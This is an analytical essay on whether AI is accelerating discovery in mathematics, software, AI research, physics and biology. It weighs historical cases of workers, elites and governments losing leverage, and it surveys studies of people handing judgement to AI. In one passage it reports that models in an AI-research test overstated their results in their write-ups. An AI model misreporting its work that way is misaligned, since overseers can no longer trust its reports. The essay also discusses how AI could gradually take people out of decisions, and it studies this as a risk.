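Much of the fall seems to come from errors in the data. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the databases list no references for many papers that do have them. If a paper has no recorded references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so a paper with six later citations scores (6 − 0) ÷ 6 = 1, the highest possible. These gaps are more common in older records, so the early decades appeared to have many highly disruptive papers, and the average score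 fell as record-keeping improved.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even without these papers. That may be right, but authors also cite more papers than they used to, which makes them more likely to cite a paper's sources along with it. The score is therefore weak evidence about discovery. Bloom and colleagues' case is much stronger because citation habits don't affect measures such as corn yields.

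### Fewer people to have ideas

Growth has continued despite falling research productivity because the number of researchers kept rising. That rise may not be able to continue, since women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average and the world's population may eventually shrink. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, finds that in standard models with a shrinking population, living standards stagnate as the population dwindles toward zero.

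In these models, ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easier ones, rather than because time passes. So if fewer people are looking, research productivity falls more slowly. Suppose, as before, that growth starts at 2% and research effort has to double every 13 years to sustain it, and that a fixed share of the population does research. If the population stays constant, average income takes about 100 years to double, compared with 35 years at a steady 2%, and then keeps rising ever more slowly. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, income approaches twice its present level but never exceeds it.

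Jones finds that a society can get trapped in stagnation if it waits too long to adopt even the best possible policy. Growth in recent decades is a poor guide to what a stable population could sustain. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* cites his estimate that 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the US since the 1950s came from temporary changes, such as the rising share of people who work in research, which can't rise forever.

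Jones also lists forces that could speed up discovery. Many people who could have been great scientists never got the chance, for example because they were women or were born in a poor part of China or India. And AI could help researchers or replace them.

AI could therefore revive growth by adding researchers, even if ideas become no easier to find. In the same model, an economy's sustainable growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of its research effort. If doubling the effort every 13 years sustains growth of 2%, doubling it every six and a half years would sustain 4%. Crawford's fourth age, with growth of 10%, would need research effort to double every 2.6 years. No human population could grow that fast, but computing power has been growing faster than that for years. The calculation assumes that AI can do every part of research, or at least that the parts it can't do don't delay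 the rest.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics has no official growth rate, but settling famous problems that people have tried and failed to solve is one sign of progress. On 19 July 2026, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when the effects of certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that this was the biggest conjecture in which AI had yet played a role.

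That record lasted until 8 September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions and carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Levent Alpöge only hours earlier, and that they were building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

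The Riemann hypothesis was proved even sooner than Anthropic expected. It says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. In August, Anthropic published a result by Claude that raised the share known to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, but Alpöge released one on 20 November.

Four days later OpenAI released a proof about how much work it takes to multiply two large matrices, the tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows and n columns, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Over several decades mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many expected it to reach 2, as a long-standing conjecture holds, so that doubling n would only quadruple the work. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of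 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof puts the exponent at 9/4, which means doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. This result improves on 2.37 but contradicts the conjecture.

The invariant subspace problem is another case where the answer was no. When a globe spins, every point moves except those on its axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, similarly, every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) tells the history. By 1973 mathematicians had proved that the answer was yes for large families of transformations. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that it was no in a broader class of spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl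 Cowen announced a proof that it was yes for Hilbert spaces, but within days someone found a gap and they withdrew it. In 2023 Enflo announced another proof that the answer was yes for Hilbert spaces.

An internal version of Claude found a counterexample on 14 November 2026, and Anthropic published it in a five-page paper on 2 December. The proof builds the transformation as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, then assumes that an invariant part exists and derives a contradiction. The paper credits a construction from OpenAI's October result on an easier version of the problem. Claude had read that result on 5 November while working on the proof.

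### Checking in a day

Bold claims in mathematics often fail, as Gallardo and Cowen's did. Most of the 2026 results have held up because they came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Claude had already used Lean in the summer to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 11 days and 13 million lines of code. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to check it.

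The Riemann proof is even longer, and checking it took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had to agree that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, since proving a different statement would not settle it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two programs confirmed that the final theorem matched the agreed statement word for word. Several independent checkers verified the proof, including two that mathematicians have proved cannot accept a false proof. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the counterexample in a similar way and passed it through three checkers. The group also confirmed that the formal version concerns Hilbert spaces and not the broader class that Enflo and Read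 had already dealt with. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean code for the matrix result passed two checkers.

On the day of the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI found problems in the 940-page proof within hours. In an earlier decade, checking it might have taken a group of specialists a year.

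Fast checking helps explain why mathematics sped up first. AI can try an argument, find that it fails and try another without waiting for anyone. Mathematics largely avoids three of the five limits on discovery that Amodei lists: slow experiments, missing data and legal restrictions.

### A backlog or a lasting change?

Mathematicians had been posing problems for centuries, and a new tool could quickly solve those that suited it and then slow down, so a burst of solutions does not yet establish a higher rate of discovery. According to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt each, as one would expect from a backlog of problems that were within reach. Bloom and colleagues' finding would then apply to AI too, as the remaining problems got harder.

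AI results are becoming material for further results, as human results always have. Claude used OpenAI's October construction within weeks to settle a harder question, and a stronger Navier–Stokes result followed the first in under three months. The Riemann proof took months of guidance from an expert and drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But half a year is too short to tell whether this will last. A better test would be whether AI opens up new areas that mathematicians find worth exploring, as well as answering old questions.

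### Why more code means few extra programs

Most researchers and engineers can't check their work as easily as mathematicians can, and the slow parts of a project limit how much AI can help. If a project takes ten months, and three of those go on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for deliveries or getting agreement from a customer, it will still take at least three months however fast AI makes the rest.

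| Speed-up of the other seven months | Project takes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.5 months | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.7 months | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 3.07 months | 3.26 times |
| No time needed at all | 3 months | 3.33 times |

If 30% of the work can't go any faster, the whole project can go at most 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3). Speeding up the rest a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves less than three more weeks.

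Software seems to be in this position. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging had only ever been about a third of a programmer's job, which implies almost the same increase in releases. If coding takes 33 of every 100 hours and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the same job takes 79 hours, so programmers can finish about 27% more. The match is probably partly luck, because 180% was the largest increase and writing more code is not the same as writing it faster.

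Downloads didn't rise to match the releases. Some of the new programs may be small tools for one team, which can be useful without many downloads, but others may have gone unused. Users have limited time to try new software, and AI hasn't increased it.

Bottlenecks can also shift. In the ten-month project, once AI does its part ten times as fast, the three slow months make up 81% of the time that remains, so everyone has a strong reason to shorten them. Sometimes this has no downside, as when a better laboratory test replaces a slow one. But if the slow part is a person checking the work, the easiest way to go faster is to check less. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to push people out of decisions, and it gets stronger as AI improves.

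### AI that improves AI

The most important case is research on AI itself, because faster progress there would speed up everything else that AI does. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following month. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

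This is the clearest sign so far of the loop that Good described in 1965. If AI accounted for the whole doubling, it must have sped up at least half of the work, because otherwise the rest alone would take more than half the old time. But outsiders can't examine the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

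For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a new way of training AI themselves. A person had recently invented a good method that the models hadn't seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

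Both findings can be right, because METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together, while Epoch AI left the models to work alone on an open-ended problem. AI can speed up research a good deal by writing the code and running the experiments while people still decide what to try. Progress would then be limited by how fast people make those decisions, and it would keep accelerating only if AI also got better at choosing what to try.

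Models could settle the invariant subspace problem but not invent a training method, perhaps partly because proofs are easier to test. A false step in a Lean proof fails within seconds, but testing a training method requires training a model, and thousands of dollars don't buy many attempts. The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. Lean would have caught that in a proof, but in most other kinds of research people would have to notice it themselves, which would make the job of Crawford's board of directors harder.

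### Physics, biology and the wider economy

Theoretical physics is close enough to mathematics to show some of the same acceleration. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, the former physicist von Hippel (2026) describes a challenge he had set AI companies. He chose a task he knew was hard because he had tried similar work himself. It was to calculate how particles interact in a simplified theory, to a level of precision that physicists call nine loops. Physicists knew in principle how to do this, but the computation seemed out of reach. Claude did it within a month. The result was more a feat of calculation than a new idea, but much of physics consists of calculations that nobody has managed to finish.

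In biology, the tools have improved faster than the results. Scientists use computer models to predict the shapes of proteins and to design new ones that might work as drugs. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 of these models about fourfold in under four weeks. In earlier work, Anthropic had let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target molecule, which few laboratories could afford. At four times the speed, the same work might cost about $2,500. But somebody still has to make and test the proteins, and Anthropic is co-sponsoring a competition that will test more than 5,000 designs in the laboratory.

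There is no comparable evidence yet of faster progress in medicine or farming as a whole, where running clinical trials and growing crops still take time. If AI were reviving discovery in these fields, Bloom and colleagues' measures should eventually show either faster-rising yields or the same gains from less research.

The national figures for May 2026 don't show a revival either, though they came before any of the famous proofs. Even a large effect would be hard to see at first. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 3%, the economy would be only 5% bigger after five years than it would have been otherwise, and an ordinary recession or recovery can hide a difference that size.

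## What history shows about peaks and about people who were no longer needed

Faster discovery would not by itself determine who gains from AI or who stays in charge. No society has had machines that could do most human work, so there is no direct precedent. But animals, workers and ruling classes have all become less useful to the people around them, and whole civilisations have peaked and declined. Several of these cases help test Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people lose influence once institutions stop needing them.

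### Horses

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made horses more useful. Railways took over the long journeys, but they also brought far more people and goods to the stations, and horses carried them from there. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the English figures. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 competition from the railway had left only one. Yet the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

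Cars and tractors reversed this. The number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. It fell by 44% in the first twenty years, 46% in the next ten and 57% in the last eight, so the yearly rate of decline rose from about 3% to 6% and then 10%. Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing plants, and the first general-purpose model that could do both appeared in 1924. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, so a farmer at the time could reasonably have expected animals and tractors to keep sharing the work.

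The economist Wassily Leontief thought human workers might go the same way. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, beginning with simple mental tasks. He therefore thought past experience was a poor guide.

Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that there is some job for which they give up less other work than a machine would. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but it only determines which job a worker should do, not whether the job pays enough to live on. In an example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (5 tons for one mile, say), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For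 each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. Its day of ploughing frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if that hauling earns a dollar and the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer will get rid of the horse.

Tractors made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Farmers replaced their horses anyway, perhaps because stables, vets and the farmers' own time still cost money. AI could similarly make food and medicine cheap without making housing cheap.

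VoxEU's *The race between machines and humans*, which presents research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, answers Leontief by arguing that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and complex tasks. When machines took over old jobs, people moved into jobs that hadn't existed. But AI threatens this advantage, since finding a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades is a new and complex task.

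Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that when AI makes something cheaper, people spend what they save on something else, so demand for human labour disappears only if none of that spending reaches a human worker. Americans spent mostly on goods in 1929 and now spend about two thirds on services, where workers get a larger share of each dollar. If AI took over 85% of the economy and workers still received 30% of the rest, the labour share would be 4.5%. Albrecht points out that this is not zero, and that the economy might be much larger by then. It would have to be about 13 times as large for workers to earn as much in total as they do with a labour share of 60%.

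Leontief himself wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) that people, unlike horses, can reason and, in a democracy, vote. According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), he joked that horses might have got money from Congress if they could have joined a political party. He hoped voters would share out the remaining work. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then stopped falling. He wanted to shorten it again, with the government supporting family incomes.

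Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own property and can revolt, though they note that the poorest half of a population generally owns about 5% of its wealth. Horses could do none of these things, so they had no control to lose. Their owners decided how many to breed, and about half of the horses that disappeared from American farms in 1956 were made into animal food. The comparison shows that demand for a kind of labour can grow for a century and then collapse, but not what happens to workers who can defend themselves. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) raises the question of what "peak human" would mean for people without property. British workers in the early nineteenth century are a closer match than horses, since most had little property and no vote.

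### Weavers and Engels' pause

At first, machines made British weavers richer. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. The cheap yarn created demand for weavers, and people could easily learn to weave on a handloom at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe the last two decades of the century as a golden age for these weavers, who may have worked only four days a week.

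Then factories began to use power looms. Britain had 2,400 of them in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and their purchasing power more than halved. Yet the number of handloom weavers kept rising, to 240,000, because they had few other ways to earn a living. The weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people.

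The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

Workers in general did better than the weavers, but not by much. Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares what workers produced with what they could buy:

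| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later rise in wages by investment. After 1800, new technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, and growing towns needed houses. Employers could not easily substitute workers for capital. Allen estimates that a 1% change in the relative cost of labour and capital changed the proportions in which employers used them by only about 0.2%. Owners of scarce capital therefore took most of the gains, and their yearly return rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists invested part of their profits. By mid-century they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. When Allen removes population growth from his model, the pause disappears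 because the country has fewer new workers to house and equip.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the period's slow wage growth is a poor precedent for fears about AI. Using newer data, he finds that between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by only 16% and real wages by 12%, so wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker did. A gap between the two opened after 1820 but was small again by 1850.

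Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers buy, such as bread, shows how well they live. Their share of income has to be calculated using the prices of what the country produces, which included cotton cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper. On that basis, he finds that the labour share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen finds that it fell. Crafts's method is the right one for measuring shares, so the claim that industrialists took income from workers is doubtful, although the collapse of the weavers' wages is not in dispute.

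Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared in later growth because new technology created new tasks for them, and because they gained votes and the right to bargain together. New tasks began to matter with the railways in the 1830s and became widespread after about 1850. Votes came too late to start the recovery in wages. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and most working men still couldn't in the 1850s, when wages were already rising. But political power may help explain why wages kept up with output later in the century.

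The pause did end, and workers were far better off by 1900, but both explanations for its ending depend on employers still needing people. In Allen's account, more capital raised wages because employers needed workers to use it. If the capital is AI that can do the workers' jobs, adding more of it won't make workers scarce. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work, nobody would demand labour. AI could produce another Engels' pause if people are still needed to direct and check it, but if they aren't, it could push wages down permanently.

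### Landowners and kings

Weavers had only their labour to sell, but AI might also weaken people who own property. Duvenaud's example is the English landowners, who missed most of the wealth that the Industrial Revolution created. He told Wiblin that they mostly knew the entrepreneurs and that, as far as he understood, they ended up slightly poorer.

The figures support the first part of this better than the second. Allen estimates that land rents were about 22% of British income in 1770 and 10% in 1860. But real rents kept rising slowly until the late nineteenth century, when cheap grain from America began to hurt British farming. So for about a hundred years, landowners as a group grew richer while their share of the economy shrank. Their disempowerment was relative, and many of them probably had little reason to notice it.

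The landowners who lost ground owned the wrong kind of property. Aristocrats with coal under their fields or land near a growing city could do very well. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, made a fortune by building a canal to carry his coal to Manchester. This supports the earlier calculation that people's eventual share depends on how much of the machine economy they own. Unlike most people today, however, the landowners began with enormous wealth and controlled Parliament. They also lost ground to other people, whom they could tax, persuade or marry, rather than to machines.

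Duvenaud's other example is the monarch who once had absolute power and became a figurehead. This history looks more like a few violent takeovers followed by negotiated surrenders than like gradual disempowerment. Parliament defeated Charles I in a civil war, and a court it had set up sentenced him to death in 1649. In 1688 William of Orange drove out James II with the help of leading politicians, and then accepted limits on his own power. French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793, which gave other kings a good reason to compromise.

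Some royal power did fade quietly once the violence was over. British monarchs can still in theory refuse to approve a law that Parliament has passed, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and trying to would now cause a crisis. A power can disappear through disuse while remaining on paper, much as Kulveit expects. But earlier revolts influenced this change, and Parliament had its own aims and could refuse to give the king money. An obedient AI system would not bargain in this way. Kings are therefore a better comparison for a struggle with AI that has its own aims than for people slowly losing control of obedient AI.

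### Governments that live on oil

The closest modern example of a government that doesn't need its people's work is one funded by oil. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, because the government collects rent on a natural resource instead of taxing what citizens earn. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments which taxed AI instead of workers would, like rentier states, lack an incentive to look after citizens. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

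This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are high-income countries whose governments provide free schooling and health care and employ many of their citizens. Saudis and Omanis cannot vote their rulers out. Their situation is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment, except that they did not have this power before the oil either. In Qatar, citizens are only about a tenth of the residents and foreigners do most of the work, yet the citizens are among the richest people in the world.

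Oil may or may not cause this lack of political power. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending make people less likely to demand a say in government, and that oil money pays for repression.

But countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. An autocracy may depend on oil because bad government has prevented other industries from growing. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

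Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a turning point. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and collected the money themselves, and the evidence that oil hinders democracy comes from the years after that. This is a good reply because the theory concerns money that reaches the government. But relying on the later years leaves fewer decades and countries to test, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

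Norway is the usual counterexample. Companies found a large oilfield there in 1969, more than half a century after all Norwegian men and women had gained the vote, and the country is still one of the most democratic in the world. Its government saves oil revenue in a fund that was worth about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2024, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government spends only a small part of the fund each year and still pays for most public services with ordinary taxes. Norway therefore shows that voters can stop their government from becoming independent of them if they already have power when the money arrives, but it doesn't show that a government will look after people it doesn't need.

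Alaskans did something similar on a smaller scale. They voted two to one to put part of the state's oil revenue in a fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee.

Venezuela shows that elections are not always enough to preserve democracy. It was a democracy for four decades after 1958, and oil provided much of the government's income. Voters then elected Hugo Chávez, who used oil money to build support while he weakened the courts and the press.

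All these governments still need some of their people and have reason to fear the rest. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and pay. He didn't need most of the recipients' labour or taxes, but he needed them not to revolt. AI might remove that need too, by policing protests.

### Why elites shared the vote

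Fear is also part of a leading explanation of how ordinary people gained political power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why the rich men who controlled nineteenth-century parliaments gave poorer people the vote, when they must have expected those voters to tax them.

In their account, elites facing a threat of revolution gave up some power to avoid losing all of it. The rich could try to calm the poor by promising higher wages or better relief. But such a threat seldom lasts, because crowds go home and leaders quarrel. Once it has passed, the rich have no reason to keep the promise, and the poor know this. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because it lets them defend the gains themselves.

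Farm labourers who had lost work to machines helped to bring about Britain's 1832 Reform Act. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, labourers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that places closer to the riots were more likely to elect politicians who supported reform. The Act did not give the labourers the vote, but later reforms built on it.

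A threat does not always succeed. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, many of them angry about weavers' wages. Troops broke up the meeting in the Peterloo Massacre, and Parliament did not reform itself for another 13 years.

Duvenaud, like Tilly, puts more weight on the state's need for capable workers and soldiers. Both explanations may be partly right. If people gained the vote because states needed them, they lose their protection when AI can do their jobs, but if they gained it because rulers feared them, they keep some protection until AI can also control crowds. Rulers have often fallen when their troops refused to shoot, so whether AI replaces soldiers and police matters at least as much as whether it replaces office workers.

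Neither explanation covers every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long campaign and a petition with almost 32,000 signatures. There was no sign of a coming revolution. Women's work mattered to the country, but it had mattered just as much when they couldn't vote. Politicians also responded to argument and to the hope of winning new supporters. People may therefore be able to keep some rights after they lose their leverage, though relying on that alone would be risky.

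### Older artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people gave much of their power to artificial agents long before computers existed. These agents are states and corporations, which can own property, make decisions and outlast everyone who works for them. In 2015 the British government repaid bonds that included debts from the South Sea Bubble of 1720, which no human borrower could have lived to do. Runciman takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in 1651 as an artificial man. He regards the rise of modern states and corporations as a first singularity.

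This comparison can support either side. States and corporations have organised vaccination, pensions and cheap travel for people who could never have arranged them alone. If control means reliably reaching one's goals, these institutions have given many people more of it. But states have also fought world wars, tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes after their own scientists knew the danger, and most people cannot now opt out of dealing with states and corporations.

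People have sometimes brought a corporation back under control. The East India Company began by trading in spices, but by 1803 it had a private army of about 200,000 and ruled much of India. After a major rebellion in 1857, the British government took over its territories. Control therefore passed to the government, another artificial agent, and not to Indians, who did not gain independence for another ninety years.

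Runciman's argument makes AI seem less new, but AI still differs greatly from states and corporations. They consist of people, and they can act only about as fast as those people can confer and decide. They are the best evidence that people can live with powerful nonhuman agents, but that evidence holds only while people inside them can leak a document or refuse an order.

### Golden ages that ended

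In *Peak Human* (2025), the Swedish historian Johan Norberg describes seven golden ages: ancient Athens, Rome, Baghdad under the Abbasid caliphs, Song China, Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic and today's English-speaking world. He argues that each flourished because it was unusually open to trade, foreigners and new ideas. In his account, decline began when people became frightened, often after a war or an epidemic, and turned to strong rulers and fixed beliefs for safety.

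Song China had printed books, paper money and gunpowder, and by one much-disputed estimate it was making 125,000 tons of iron a year by 1078. The Mongols finished conquering it in 1279. The Ming emperors who followed the Mongols banned private overseas trade and, in the 1430s, ended the state voyages that had reached Africa. China still had clever people and most of its technology, but in Norberg's account its rulers chose stability over experiment.

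Progress peaked in these places because of human decisions and outside attacks, not because people had run out of discoveries. That counts against Stent and Horgan, at least for the past. It also suggests that fear of AI could end a golden age if it led governments to shut down research and trade in general. But seven cases an author chose cannot prove that openness causes golden ages. Rich cities attract foreigners and new ideas, so openness may be partly a result of success. Fear can also be justified, as fear of the Mongols was.

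Earlier golden ages ended in one place while other places carried on. Scholars in Baghdad translated and extended Greek science, and Europeans later learned it from Arabic books. People could start again elsewhere because no single system served the whole world. A few companies now supply most of the AI that businesses use, so a serious mistake could reach many countries at once. After each of the six golden ages on Norberg's list that have ended, people still created whatever came next.

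### Which comparisons carry weight

| Case | What it supports | Where the likeness to AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | Demand for a kind of labour can collapse after long growth | Horses never owned property, voted or revolted |
| Engels' pause | Workers can wait decades for the gains, and then receive them | Employers still needed workers |
| English landowners | Owners can grow richer while their share shrinks | They lost ground to other people |
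| Monarchs | Formal power can become empty | Revolts did much of the work |
| Oil states | People can live well with little say | Rulers still need some people and fear the rest |
| Extension of the vote | People can turn a brief threat into lasting power | AI could weaken the threat |
| States and corporations | People can live with powerful artificial agents | These agents consist of people |
| Golden ages | Progress can peak through human choices | Other societies could carry on |

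The weavers and the oil states deserve the most weight because they involve people whose labour or taxes became less important to those in power, and because researchers can measure some of what followed. The weavers had neither votes nor wealth, and became poor while their industry boomed. Many Gulf citizens have wealth but no vote, and live comfortably for as long as their rulers can afford it and see a reason to pay. Norwegians could vote before their country had oil, and used their votes to keep the government dependent on its citizens. Venezuelans lost much of their power even though they had voted for decades, so having rights early improves people's chances of keeping power but doesn't guarantee it.

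The example of the landowners supports a narrower point, that the gap between wealth and influence in Kulveit and colleagues' argument can be real. The example of horses shows only that the market doesn't guarantee work. Kings and golden ages are weaker evidence about AI because war and revolt explain so much of what happened to them.

In none of these cases did a society stop needing nearly everyone. The recovery after Engels' pause therefore can't show that wages would recover from AI, and the oil states can't show that governments would abandon their citizens. The cases do suggest that people bargain best while others still depend on them. The Norwegians settled who would control the oil money while the fund was still empty, whereas the weavers were petitioning Parliament after their wages had collapsed.

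## Are people already giving up skill and judgement to AI?

So many people now use AI that researchers no longer have to rely on history for evidence of its effects on them. They have mostly studied individuals, looking at whether doctors miss more without AI once they are used to having it, whether students learn less, and whether people let a chatbot settle questions they would once have settled themselves. All of these can be described as dependence, though some kinds of dependence are harmless.

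### Using a tool, losing a skill and handing over a judgement

Suppose a driver with a good sense of direction buys a satellite navigation device. At first she is just using a tool she could manage without. After some years she can't cross the city unaided, so she has lost a skill. If she then asks an AI system where to spend her weekends and goes wherever it suggests, she has handed over a judgement.

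She can lose the skill without losing any control. She may even have gained some, because she gets lost less often. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say the same of people who can't navigate by the stars but have GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

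Losing a skill to a machine matters if people can no longer tell when the machine is wrong. A driver who doesn't know which side of the river she lives on won't notice when the device sends her the wrong way, and a doctor who can't read a scan has no grounds for overruling the software that reads it. The loss also matters if the tool can fail when people need it, or if they learned what they wanted by using the skill. Someone who has never wandered around her city may not know which parts of it she would like. And it matters how many other people still have the skill, because if everyone forgets the roads, nobody can tell a driver that her map is wrong.

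### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and rate each relevant one from "none" to "severe".

The models checked for three kinds of distortion. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her view of reality by telling her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could distort her value judgement by leading her to put jobs above wildlife against her own values. Or it could distort her action by writing a letter to the council, at her request, that didn't express what she thought.

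| Distortion | What counted as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

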